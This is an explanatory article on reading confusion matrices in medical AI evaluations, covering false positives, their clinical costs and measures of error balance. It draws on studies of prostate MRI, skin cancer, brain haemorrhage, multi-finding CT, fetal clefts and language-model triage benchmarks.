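Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared false positives at equal sensitivity. On 400 scans, 62 radiologists had an average sensitivity of 89.4%, and at that level their AI system had 50.4% fewer false positives. A stricter threshold can't produce this result, so the AI discriminated better than the radiologists in the test. But those radiologists were reading for a study, so Saha and colleagues also compared the AI with the original hospital readings of 1,000 scans, made by radiologists who knew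 the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At an equal sensitivity of 96.1%, the specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the hospital readings, which means the AI produced about as many false positives as the hospital radiologists.

### When a clinician supplies only one point

A clinician who answers only yes or no gives no score to set a threshold on, so their results form a single point instead of an ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, relate the position of that point to the clinician's "aggressiveness", or willingness to diagnose disease, which differs between clinicians and can change in the same clinician.

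The easiest remedy is to keep the clinician's point fixed and adjust the AI's threshold. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on a melanoma study that took this approach. On average, dermatologists detected 86.6% of melanomas and correctly cleared 71.3% of harmless lesions. When the researchers tuned their neural network to clear the same 71.3%, it detected 95% of the melanomas, so the dermatologists' point lay below the network's curve. When the clinician's point is below the curve, the AI usually has some threshold that gives both fewer false positives and fewer missed cases than the clinician. No such threshold exists if the clinician's point is above the curve.

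A threshold chosen on the test patients makes the AI look better than it is, so researchers should fix it on other patients first. The average of many clinicians' points also tends to lie below the curve that best describes them, which makes that average easy for the AI to beat.

Alternatively, the clinician can grade each case by suspicion, on at least five levels, which also gives a curve. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) does this for one radiologist's readings of mammograms and compares the resulting curve, with an AUC of 0.934, to a better one for an AI. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object to grading where doctors don't normally grade. Radiologists report that a lung nodule is there or isn't, so their scores on a 100-point scale invented for a study may reflect how they use the scale. This objection largely doesn't apply to mammograms and prostate scans,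 which radiologists grade in ordinary work.

No adjustment is necessary when either the AI or the clinicians have both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, because a difference in threshold alone can't explain the gap. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, radiologists working with a multidisciplinary team had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 73%, compared with 95% and 67% for the AI. The AI still met the study's standard of being at most a set margin worse than the radiologists.

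### Skin cancer: fewer false positives from the AI

A June 2026 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas of Claude Bernard University in Lyon, compared 652 physicians with PanDerm, an AI model for skin images. The 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the image-only version of PanDerm identified 94% of benign lesions as benign, compared with 65% for the physicians. For every 100 benign lesions, PanDerm therefore produced six false positives and the physicians produced 35.

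Physicians as a whole had much lower specificity than PanDerm, 65% against 94%, and seem to have had no higher sensitivity. Balanced accuracy, here the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82 for PanDerm and 0.65 for the physicians, so their sensitivities must have been about 70% and 65% respectively. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, describes the physicians as accepting false positives to avoid missing cancers, and Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) states that they had higher sensitivity than the AI, but the published figures don't support this for physicians as a whole.

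The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity of any group. Whether they also discriminated better than PanDerm depends on how many harmless lesions they called malignant. The AUCs, 0.91 for PanDerm and 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, suggest that PanDerm's advantage over the whole group did not come only from a strict threshold. A clinic would still want to lower that threshold, because at 70% sensitivity PanDerm misses three in ten malignant lesions. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, PanDerm could catch 90% of malignant lesions and keep its specificity above 70%.

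Naming the lesion was harder for the AI than sorting benign from malignant. Across nine diagnostic categories, accuracy rose with experience in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lighted magnifier:

| Who | Accuracy over nine categories |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image only | 72.2% |
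| PanDerm with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

*Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (Smith, 2026) adds a figure of 68.2% for physicians with under three years of experience, presumably those with one to three. PanDerm's image-only version did not differ significantly from physicians with three to ten years. The version given more information had the highest specificity, 97%, but named lesions less accurately, so a low false-positive count on the yes-or-no question is a poor measure of how often diseases are confused with each other.

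### Brain haemorrhage: fewer false positives from the radiologists

In the Moscow study, by contrast, the AI programs produced more false positives than the radiologists. Among 2,308 scans without a bleed, the programs flagged 293 and the radiologists reported a bleed in four. The radiologists also missed fewer of the 1,101 real bleeds (12, against 45 for the programs), so their low false positive count did not come from being more reluctant to report a bleed.

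The radiologists, however, could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, so the study compares AI alone with radiologists assisted by AI. The two experts who set the reference diagnosis could see both the AI's output and the radiologists' reports. These two features of the design probably favour the radiologists, although they seem unlikely to account for a gap of 293 to four. Nobody measured how many false positives the same radiologists would have had without AI.

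The paper's agreement table shows that radiologists reported no bleed on 305 scans that the AI had flagged. Of these, 12 were real bleeds, and the other 293 made up all of the AI's false positives. The radiologists' four false positives were therefore all on scans that the AI had not flagged.

The 293 also depends on how the makers set their programs. One program produced 153 of them, with a specificity of 75.4%, and the other two produced 80 and 60, with specificities of 91.2% and 92.3%. Each program had its own sample of scans, but the AUCs were close together, between 0.917 and 0.935, and the program with the most false positives also had the highest sensitivity. A lower threshold is a likely reason for much of its excess. If all three had matched the best specificity, the total would have been about 180, which is still far more than four. (A footnote in the paper uses 368 instead of 293,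 but the three programs' counts add up to 293.)

### What false positives cost

The smallest harm from a false positive is lost time. In the teleradiology service, radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan that the AI had wrongly flagged, and 8 minutes 38 seconds to read a clear scan that it hadn't flagged. Over 14 months, the extra 62 seconds for each of 4,464 false flags added up to about 77 hours of radiologists' time. That seems modest for a national service, but according to the paper, the extra time could outweigh the program's benefits where bleeds are rare.

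False positives burden patients more when they lead to more invasive tests. In a study of over 3.5 million screening mammograms in the United States, nearly 10% gave a false positive. MDedge reports that 5.8% of the mammograms were false positives that led to immediate extra imaging, 2.7% to a recommendation for another mammogram within months, and 1.3% to a recommendation for a biopsy. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* treats recall, early follow-up and biopsy as separate outcomes. Comparisons of AI with clinicians would benefit from doing the same, because a reduction in false positives is worth more when it avoids biopsies than when it avoids second images.

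A false positive can also lead to a missed case later. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *False Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* reports that 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false positive with a recommendation for early follow-up and 67% after one with a recommendation for biopsy. Some of the women who don't return will develop cancer, and a confusion matrix for the first mammogram can't include those missed cases.

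For prostate cancer, the main harm from false positives is overdiagnosis, the discovery of disease that would never have harmed the patient. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, about nine in ten false positives, for both the AI and the radiologists, were men with a slow-growing cancer that often needs no treatment, which the reference standard counts as negative. The AI flagged 73 such men and the radiologists 93, so the AI spared some men an unwelcome diagnosis, but it also missed more significant cancers.

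Wrong diagnoses of pulmonary embolism lead to repeat scans and sometimes to drugs that prevent clotting. Kidson, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up*, studied 260 patients in whom a CT scan done for another purpose had seemed to show an embolism. Doctors ordered a dedicated scan for 65 of them, and 31 of the 65 turned out to have no embolism. At least one of the 31 had been treated for one. Nearly half is not the error rate for all such reports, because the 65 were the doubtful cases and expert review upheld 91% of the reports on the other patients. Radiologists had sounded confident in only 29% of the reports that proved wrong, against 68% of those that proved right. If a matrix records only "embolism", a tentative suggestion that proves wrong counts the same as a firm diagnosis that does.

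Anticoagulants can do serious harm. *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation For low-risk patiEnts with isolated SubSegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, the plan for a randomised trial, puts the risk of major bleeding on them at up to 5% in 90 days.

Finally, people start to ignore a source of frequent false alarms. The best figures come from the drug warnings that hospital software shows doctors as they prescribe. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, doctors override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions. One medical centre's system produced 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant, so about four mattered. The centre withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how doctors get into the habit of overriding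 alerts and then overlook the true ones as well. This may have happened to the Moscow radiologists. They were right 96% of the time when they dismissed a flag, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues don't know why the radiologists dismissed the 12 real bleeds.

### When a low count is a warning

When a disease can kill quickly, few false positives may mean that the diagnostician is too reluctant to diagnose it, as the fictional AI is.

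Among the 1,000 people, 950 of them healthy, the AI raises 133 fewer false alarms than the clinician. About 119 of these are for pneumonia, nine or ten for heart failure, and only about five for embolism. Even if all five people took anticoagulants for 90 days, a 5% risk of major bleeding would mean an expected 0.25 major bleeds. But the AI also tells two or three more of the ten people with an embolism that they are healthy, which is too much harm for so small a benefit. For pneumonia, the AI avoids 119 false alarms and calls one or two more patients healthy, which many doctors might accept. Harm weights and a measure called net benefit can make such judgments explicit, but the counts alone suggest keeping the strict threshold for pneumonia and lowering the one for embolism.

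A serious counterargument is that doctors may already look for embolism too readily. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* reports that about 25% of patients scanned for a suspected embolism had one in the 2000s, compared with around 5% in recent trials. According to the trial plan, diagnoses rose by 80% between 1998 and 2006, while deaths from embolism stayed level or fell. Many of the additional clots are small and lie in the outermost arteries of the lung, where a positive scan may be correct as little as 25% of the time. In *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots*, R V, Machur and colleagues (2026) regard it as an open question whether anticoagulants do more good than harm for low-risk patients with such clots.

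If the 11 embolisms that the AI called healthy among the original 400 patients were all of this small kind, missing them might have done little harm and even prevented some bleeding. But some of those patients could die if the clots were large and near the heart. The confusion matrix counts small and large embolisms in the same row, so anyone judging the AI's low count would have to check the 11 scans.

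## Measuring balance across diseases

Whether the fictional AI or the clinician makes more balanced errors depends on the measure. The AI recognises 94% of healthy people but only 52.5% of people with an embolism, while the clinician recognises between 80% and 92.5% of people in each of the four categories. Most readers would say that the clinician's errors are more balanced on this measure. However, 80 of the 400 people have pneumonia, and the clinician diagnoses it 113 times while the AI diagnoses it 81 times. The AI is more balanced when the number of diagnoses is compared with the number of cases.

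People use "balanced errors" in three senses. It can mean even sensitivity, where the diagnostician recognises every disease about equally well. It can mean matching totals, where each disease has about as many false positives as false negatives. Or it can mean no bias in severity, where the diagnostician overstates how ill patients are about as often as they understate it. Errors can be balanced in one sense but not another, in real studies as well as invented ones.

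### Even sensitivity

| Category | Clinician's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 80% | 94% |
| Pneumonia | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Heart failure | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| Embolism | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Average (balanced accuracy) | 87.2% | 77.6% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 12.5 points | 41.5 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each diagnosis, including "healthy", for which sensitivity is the share of healthy people called healthy. It distinguishes two diagnosticians who tied at 85% on plain accuracy, but it doesn't show how evenly each performs across diseases. For example, sensitivities of 100%, 100%, 100% and 20% average 80%, and so do four sensitivities of 80%. To judge evenness, a reader needs the gap between the highest and lowest sensitivities, or at least the lowest one.

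Plain accuracy averages the same four sensitivities but weights each by the number of people in that group. Healthy people make up half of the 400, and people with an embolism make up a tenth. If the AI missed every embolism, its accuracy would fall only from 85% to 79.8%, while its balanced accuracy would fall from 77.6% to 64.4%.

In *Machine learning-based radiomics using MRI* (2025), for example, radiologists looked at scans of 62 children with one of two inherited muscle diseases, Duchenne dystrophy and the milder Becker dystrophy. They recognised 39 of the 41 children with Duchenne but only four of the 21 with Becker. Their accuracy was 69%, only slightly above the 66% they would have scored by diagnosing every child with Duchenne. Their balanced accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for giving every child that diagnosis.

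In machine learning papers, a macro average gives each category equal weight. A micro average pools the counts from all categories first, so each patient has equal weight. When every patient gets exactly one diagnosis, macro-averaged sensitivity is balanced accuracy and micro-averaged sensitivity is plain accuracy. Micro-averaged positive predictive value is also plain accuracy, because each error is a false negative for one category and a false positive for another.

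If a test has the same number of cases of each disease, the macro and micro averages are equal, and neither shows whether a model does poorly on one disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026) tested two AI models on 50 cases each of four blistering diseases of the mouth. By either average, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 92% of cases and Gemini Pro 3 in 86%, but their sensitivities for linear IgA disease were 76% and 60%.

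How good a balanced accuracy score is also depends on the number of categories. In *Perilesional and Contextual Radiomic Features Improve Differentiation of Odontogenic Cysts* (2026), a model reached 48.7% and human readers about 45% on four types of jaw lesion. These scores are poor, but they are above the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. With two categories, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 48.7% would be slightly worse than chance.

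When categories count equally, a few patients in a small category can change the result a lot. Among the 400, one person with an embolism affects balanced accuracy as much as five healthy people. Small categories also make it hard to establish that sensitivity is similar across categories. In *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026), an AI that classified 150 images of the throat had sensitivities of 85% for healthy, 88% for low-risk and 89% for high-risk cases, but the margin of error for the healthy cases runs from 61% to 100%.

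### Matching totals

Comparing row totals with column totals shows whether a diagnostician gives a diagnosis too often or too rarely.

| Category | People who belong in it | Clinician's total | AI's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 200 | 165 | 215 |
| Pneumonia | 80 | 113 | 81 |
| Heart failure | 80 | 81 | 76 |
| Embolism | 40 | 41 | 28 |

The difference between the two totals is the number of patients wrongly given the diagnosis minus the number wrongly denied it. The clinician wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in 39 patients and missed it in 6, a difference of 33, while the AI wrongly diagnosed it in 15 and missed it in 14, a difference of 1. Making the totals match for every disease would require changing 35 of the clinician's answers but only 16 of the AI's.

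A matching total doesn't mean that the right people got the diagnosis. The AI's total for pneumonia is only one too high because its 15 false positives almost cancel its 14 false negatives. That total might be accurate enough for a manager deciding how many antibiotics to order, but the AI still missed 14 patients who had pneumonia.

Totals also depend heavily on which people are examined. Of the 1,000 people in the previous section, 950 are healthy and ten have an embolism. With the same error rates as before, the AI would diagnose about 20 embolisms in this group. That is twice as many as there are, whereas before it diagnosed too few, and it would still miss nearly half of the real ones.

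Clinicians can over-diagnose by a wide margin. *Noninvasive Risk Stratification Based on Renal Tubular Injury Phenotypes* (2026) covers 668 readings by clinicians looking for reflux, the backward flow of urine towards a child's kidney. Reflux was present in 190, and the clinicians diagnosed it in 336. In the study by Gulen and colleagues, there were 24 mixed disorders; the physicians diagnosed 30 and GPT-4o diagnosed 18.

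Counts and rates of errors can also lead to opposite conclusions. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* (2026) tested an AI on 3,746 bone X-rays, with no clinician for comparison. The AI called 80 benign lesions malignant and 37 malignant lesions benign, so by count it over-diagnosed cancer. But it misclassified only 5.2% of the benign lesions and 10.8% of the malignant ones, so by rate it was more likely to get a malignant lesion wrong. A hospital needs the counts to plan its biopsies, while the rate matters more to a patient with a malignant lesion.

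### Lean in severity

Emergency departments triage patients, or sort them by urgency. Over-triage means treating a patient as more urgent than they are, and under-triage means treating them as less urgent. The same idea applies to diagnoses once someone has ranked them by severity. Suppose healthy ranks lowest, pneumonia and heart failure share the middle rank, and embolism ranks highest. The clinician then overstates severity 42 times and understates it nine times, while the AI overstates it 16 times and understates it 35 times. Each also confuses pneumonia with heart failure nine times. The ranking is a judgment, and a bad pneumonia can be more urgent than a small clot.

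The extra cases that Ferber and colleagues constructed to test MIRA's decisions on admission need no such ranking, because there are only two answers:

| Cases | Needed admission: admitted | Needed admission: sent home | Could go home: admitted | Could go home: sent home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embolism | 20 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Pneumonia | 18 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Balanced accuracy was 85% for embolism and 93.2% for pneumonia, but those averages don't show that all nine errors were unnecessary admissions. If both types of error were equally likely, all six embolism errors would be of the same type about 3% of the time, and all three pneumonia errors would be 25% of the time. The tendency toward unnecessary admissions is therefore fairly convincing for embolism but could easily be chance for pneumonia.

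Even the embolism result is weaker than it looks. Ferber and colleagues made each set of 40 cases from ten templates with four variants each, so misreading a single template could account for several of MIRA's six errors. MIRA correctly admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay, but that result is compatible with it wrongly sending home up to about 9% of such patients, or more if it tends to get variants of the same template all right or all wrong.

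MIRA recorded its decisions with a tool that counted a stay for observation as an admission. Some of the nine unnecessary admissions may therefore have been for one night in hospital as a precaution. No clinician judged these cases, so nobody knows whether doctors would also have erred toward admission, or done so more than MIRA did.

### Sixteen findings on a CT scan

An AI and clinicians can each be less accurate for some diseases than for others, and those diseases can differ. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), some of whom are affiliated with the program's maker, compared a commercial program with four radiologists on 229 scans of the chest and abdomen from Spanish hospitals. Each side judged whether each of 16 findings was present in each scan, which makes 3,664 yes-or-no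 answers. Two senior radiologists set the reference answers.

The program missed 161 of the 1,328 findings that were present and reported 262 that were not there. Each radiologist missed between 470 and 562 and reported between 5 and 27 that were not there. In total, the program reported 8% more findings than were present, and every radiologist reported at least a third fewer.

Nechaev and colleagues give an AUC for most findings. Because the answers were only yes or no, each AUC is simply the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A selection shows how different the weak spots were:

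| Finding | Scans with it | Four radiologists | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney lesions | 148 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Liver lesions | 97 | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Cloudy areas in the lung | 144 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Urinary stones | 22 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Lung nodules | 96 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Emphysema | 98 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Widened pulmonary artery | 54 | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.96 |
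| Rib fractures | 63 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Low bone density in the spine | 126 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.90 |

Of the 15 findings with published figures, all four radiologists beat the program on six and the program beat all four on eight, though one of those leads is only in the third decimal place.

The figures for urinary stones imply that the program found one of the 22, while the radiologists found 12 to 14. Nechaev and colleagues suggest that the program missed stones because of contrast dye, which can hide them. The dye can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists read the same scans.

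The radiologists' weakest findings have a different explanation. The program measures the width of the artery and the density of the spine on every scan and applies a fixed cut-off. The radiologists judged by eye or measured by hand, and they reported low bone density in almost none of the patients who had it, probably because they weren't in the habit of looking for it. The patient's report is still incomplete, but the omission is weak evidence of what the radiologists could have seen if they had measured.

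This matters for the overall result. The program scores 0.883 to the best radiologist's 0.815 when all the answers are pooled, and 0.858 to 0.789 when the 15 published figures are averaged, so micro and macro averaging give nearly the same gap. The choice of findings makes a large difference, because every radiologist would have beaten the program on a list restricted to lesions, stones and cloudy lungs.

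The balance between the program's false positives and misses also depends on which errors one counts. Most of its 423 errors were false positives, but Nechaev and colleagues rated only about 23 errors as likely to change a patient's treatment or main diagnosis, and 20 of these were misses, including eight liver lesions.

### A comparison cell by cell

*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* includes confusion matrices for the AI, for each radiologist and for majority votes among them. The test set had 2,980 healthy fetuses, 18 with a cleft lip, and 170 with a cleft lip and palate. The paper describes the senior radiologists' false-positive and false-negative rates as low and balanced. Their majority vote had average rates of 4.11% for false negatives and 0.39% for false positives. The AI's rates were much closer together, at 1.67% for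 false negatives and 1.01% for false positives.

These are all macro averages over the three categories. They and the other printed scores are enough to work out the underlying counts. The "best senior" below is the senior radiologist with the fewest errors.

| | Fetuses | AI | Best senior | Vote of three seniors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy, called healthy | 2,980 | 2,971 | 2,976 | 2,979 |
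| Cleft lip, recognised | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Cleft lip and palate, recognised | 170 | 162 | 164 | 168 |
| All diagnoses of cleft lip | | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| All diagnoses of cleft lip and palate | | 162 | 167 | 169 |
| False alarms | | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed cases | | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mix-ups between clefts | | 3 | 4 | 2 |

(Two of the best senior's printed sensitivities, those for the two kinds of cleft, contradict the error rates printed beside them. The counts here follow the error rates, which agree with the other scores.)

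The AI made three kinds of error. It diagnosed nine healthy fetuses with a cleft lip, mostly because blurred images hid the upper lip. Among fetuses with a cleft lip and palate, it called five healthy and diagnosed three with a cleft lip alone.

The AI has the highest average sensitivity, 98.3% against 95.9% for the senior radiologists' vote, entirely because it recognised two more cleft lips, all 18 compared with 16. A macro average weights each diagnostic category equally, so each cleft lip counts as much as 166 healthy fetuses. When the type of cleft is ignored, the vote detected 186 of 188 clefts and the AI 183. The AI made 17 errors, compared with 12 for the best senior and five for the vote. A vote of three junior radiologists also made fewer errors than the AI, 13, but its average sensitivity was 89.9% because five of those errors were missed cleft lips.

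The word "balanced" suits the seniors if it refers to totals. Their vote diagnosed 18 cleft lips, which matches the true number, and 169 clefts of lip and palate out of a true 170, whereas the AI diagnosed 30 cleft lips. The AI's three sensitivities are more even, ranging from 95.3% to 100%, while the vote's range from 88.9% to almost 100%. But the vote's 88.9% comes from missing two of the 18 cleft lips, and two cases are too few to settle which is really more even.

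The paper says this test set mirrors real-world incidence, but about one fetus in 17 in the set has a cleft, and the paper gives the incidence among live births as about one in 700. At the same error rates, among 7,000 fetuses, ten of them with clefts, the AI would raise about 21 false alarms, the best senior about nine, and the vote two or three. The AI's totals would then be far from matching. The paper recommends the AI only as an aid to radiologists, with an expert to confirm its findings.

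### When errors should be uneven

The main argument for even sensitivity is that uneven sensitivity makes patients with some diseases bear a disproportionate share of the errors. People with an embolism are a tenth of the 400 fictional patients, but they account for 19 of the AI's 60 errors, nearly a third. They can't protect themselves by choosing the clinician, because they don't know they have an embolism until someone diagnoses it.

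Accuracy is also more predictable when sensitivity is similar across diseases. If sensitivity were 85% for every disease, accuracy would be 85% in any mix of these patients. If sensitivity varies, accuracy can fall as low as the lowest sensitivity. As long as the error rates for each disease stay the same, the clinician's accuracy can't fall below 80% in any mix, while the AI's could fall to 52.5% in a clinic that received only patients with an embolism.

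But evenness is a poor goal on its own. The easiest way to make the AI more even would be to let it get worse at recognising healthy people, which would not help patients with an embolism. Some diseases are also harder to recognise from the information available. A system can reach the same sensitivity for them only by giving the diagnosis more readily, which causes more false positives among other patients.

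Deliberate imbalance is easiest to justify when one error is far worse than the other. Sending home someone with a dangerous clot can kill them, while an unnecessary night in hospital rarely does, so a good doctor making MIRA's decisions would also want most errors to be unnecessary admissions. If the two errors were equally common, the doctor would wrongly send home one patient for every patient admitted unnecessarily.

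But it is easy to excuse any imbalance afterwards as caution. *AI calls the bluff* (2026) describes a radiologist who sorted breast lesions into benign ones and an aggressive type of cancer that can look benign. The radiologist called 25 of 62 benign lesions malignant, and was least confident when making this kind of error. According to the paper, this suggests that the radiologist chose the safer answer when in doubt. That is plausible, but the caution did not help much, since the radiologist also called about 15 of 52 cancers benign.

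A deliberate imbalance should favour the less harmful error and give high sensitivity for the dangerous disease. MIRA's admissions meet both criteria, although the evidence is limited to 80 constructed cases. The fictional clinician's 30 false alarms for pneumonia are also the less harmful error, but a sensitivity of 92.5% may not justify that many. The fictional AI fails because its sensitivity is lowest for the disease that is most dangerous to miss.

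A hospital could therefore set a minimum sensitivity for each disease before the test, with higher minimums where a miss does more harm, and accept uneven results above them. With minimums of 85% for embolism and 80% for pneumonia and heart failure, the clinician would pass and the AI would fail, but only on embolism. The hospital would also need to limit false positives, because a diagnostician can reach any minimum for one disease by diagnosing everyone with it.

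## Finding concentrated errors

Minimum sensitivities would reveal the fictional AI's weakness on embolism, but not whether the embolisms it misses have anything in common. If they do, someone can look for the cause. Errors can be concentrated in a few cells of the confusion matrix, in a few kinds of patient, or in the same few cases. Checking for each of these requires more detailed records than checking for the one before.

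### Cells of the matrix

The quickest way to check for concentrated errors is to calculate the largest cell's share of all errors. The clinician made 60 errors, and 30 of them (50%) were diagnoses of pneumonia in healthy people. The AI also made 60 errors, and its largest cell, people with an embolism diagnosed as healthy, accounts for 11 of them (18%).

The effective number of cells also takes the other cells into account. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares, where each cell's share is its errors divided by the total. If all the errors fall in one cell, the effective number is one, and if they fall equally in five cells, it is five. Four categories give 12 cells for errors, so the maximum here is 12. The clinician has about 3.5 effective cells and the AI about 9.4. Sixty errors spread at random over 12 cells would give about 10, so by this measure the AI's errors have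 almost no pattern.

But the counts depend on who was in the test. There were 200 healthy people for the clinician to get wrong and only 40 people with an embolism for the AI to get wrong. As a rate, the AI's worst cell is almost twice as bad as the clinician's:

| | Clinician | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest cell | Healthy called pneumonia | Embolism called healthy |
| Share of all errors | 50% | 18% |
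| Effective number of cells | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| Errors in that cell as a share of its row | 15% | 27.5% |
| Effective number of cells if all rows were equally large | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The last line assumes the same error rates in a test with equal numbers of people in each category. The two diagnosticians' errors are then about equally concentrated, so most of the apparent difference came from the 200 healthy people. Counts are still the right guide for a department that wants to prevent as many errors as possible, because correcting the clinician's habit with pneumonia could remove half of them.

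The effective number also falls when there are few errors. Ten errors placed at random in 12 cells would give only about six effective cells, so a very accurate diagnostician's errors look more concentrated than a poor one's. The effective number also depends on how finely the researchers divide the diseases, because merging two that are often confused, such as gallstones with and without inflammation, can remove the largest cell.

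### Triage by language models

Some language models concentrate their errors far more than either fictional diagnostician. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three models on 200 synthetic cases of feverish illness, based on records from 19 Nigerian health centres. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the health centre, referral the same day and immediate referral. The counts below follow from the rates in the paper:

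| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency (100 cases) rated same-day | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Same-day (60 cases) rated emergency | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| Same-day rated as treatable at the centre | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Treatable at the centre (40 cases) but referred | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| All errors | 74 | 64 | 108 |
| Share in the largest cell | 69% | 53% | 71% |

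Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifies 85% of middle-category cases as emergencies. Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B downgrades 77 of the 100 emergencies by one level. The safety score in an earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as unsafe only if the model kept the patient at the health centre. All three models score 100% on it because the downgraded patients are still referred, only later.

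If a health centre treated every "refer today" from Llama 3.1 8B as "refer now", this crude rule would correct most of the model's errors. All 100 emergencies would go straight to hospital, along with 31 patients whom the model had correctly rated as less urgent. Accuracy would rise from 46% to 69%, just above the best of the three models. The rule does well partly because half of the test cases are emergencies, and it doesn't help the 29 patients who need a referral and don't get one.

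Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly the same share of its errors in one cell, but a relabelling rule would not help it. It answers "refer now" for the 51 over-escalated patients and for all 100 real emergencies, so lowering every such answer by one level would do more harm than good. Relabelling works only when most of the patients who get a certain answer should have got a different one. Separating the 51 from the 100 would require retraining the model, changing its instructions or adding a second check.

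The direction of a model's errors can also depend on how people ask the question. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, had 12 models rate the urgency of 527 cases on a four-level scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick a level, it rated 18.2% of cases too urgent and 5.7% not urgent enough. When it replied in ordinary conversation and another model judged how urgent the advice sounded, 5.7% were too urgent and 19.9% not urgent enough. All 12 models shifted the same way. In emergencies, the models often suggested calling a doctor first and listed the reasons for going to hospital further down. A hospital that tests a model with fixed options and then lets patients chat with it could therefore guard against the wrong error.

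Two older models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, made almost no errors on cases in *AcuityBench*'s second most urgent category, but only because they put most cases in that category. In a confusion matrix, this pattern appears as one column containing most of the cases.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) also reports downgrading by one level, in a much larger test of a triage tool for patients. The test used 10,030 cases and the five-level scale of American emergency departments. The tool under-rated 67.1% of the 1,185 most urgent (level 1) cases, almost always by one level. These cases were 12% of the total, but their downgrades to level 2 made up 58.9% of all the tool's under-triage. Both levels may lead to the same advice for a patient at home, which is to go to hospital now, but the difference could be fatal in a hospital queue.

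### Kinds of patient that the categories hide

A confusion matrix groups all patients with the same disease in one row, so it doesn't show that a diagnostician may recognise one form of the disease well and another badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example was a program that looked for pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest, on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the patients with pneumothorax already had one. The program had apparently learned to recognise the drain, so it performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

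Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search for such groups. First, a specialist can label the subtypes before the test. For hip fractures, this showed that sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 91.1% for fractures of one part of the bone. Those made up 13% of the fractures but about seven of the program's 12 or so misses. Second, a specialist can read through the errors looking for a pattern. A radiologist noticed the missing drains this way. Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right feature.

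The third method is to have a computer sort the images into groups of similar ones, then compare the groups' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax images, 84% of the images in the group with few errors showed chest drains, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. On a second set of X-rays, of bones and joints, the groups did not correspond to anything useful.

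*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version of this method to a model that looks for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, the model's sensitivity was 0.47 overall, 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 groups that the method found.

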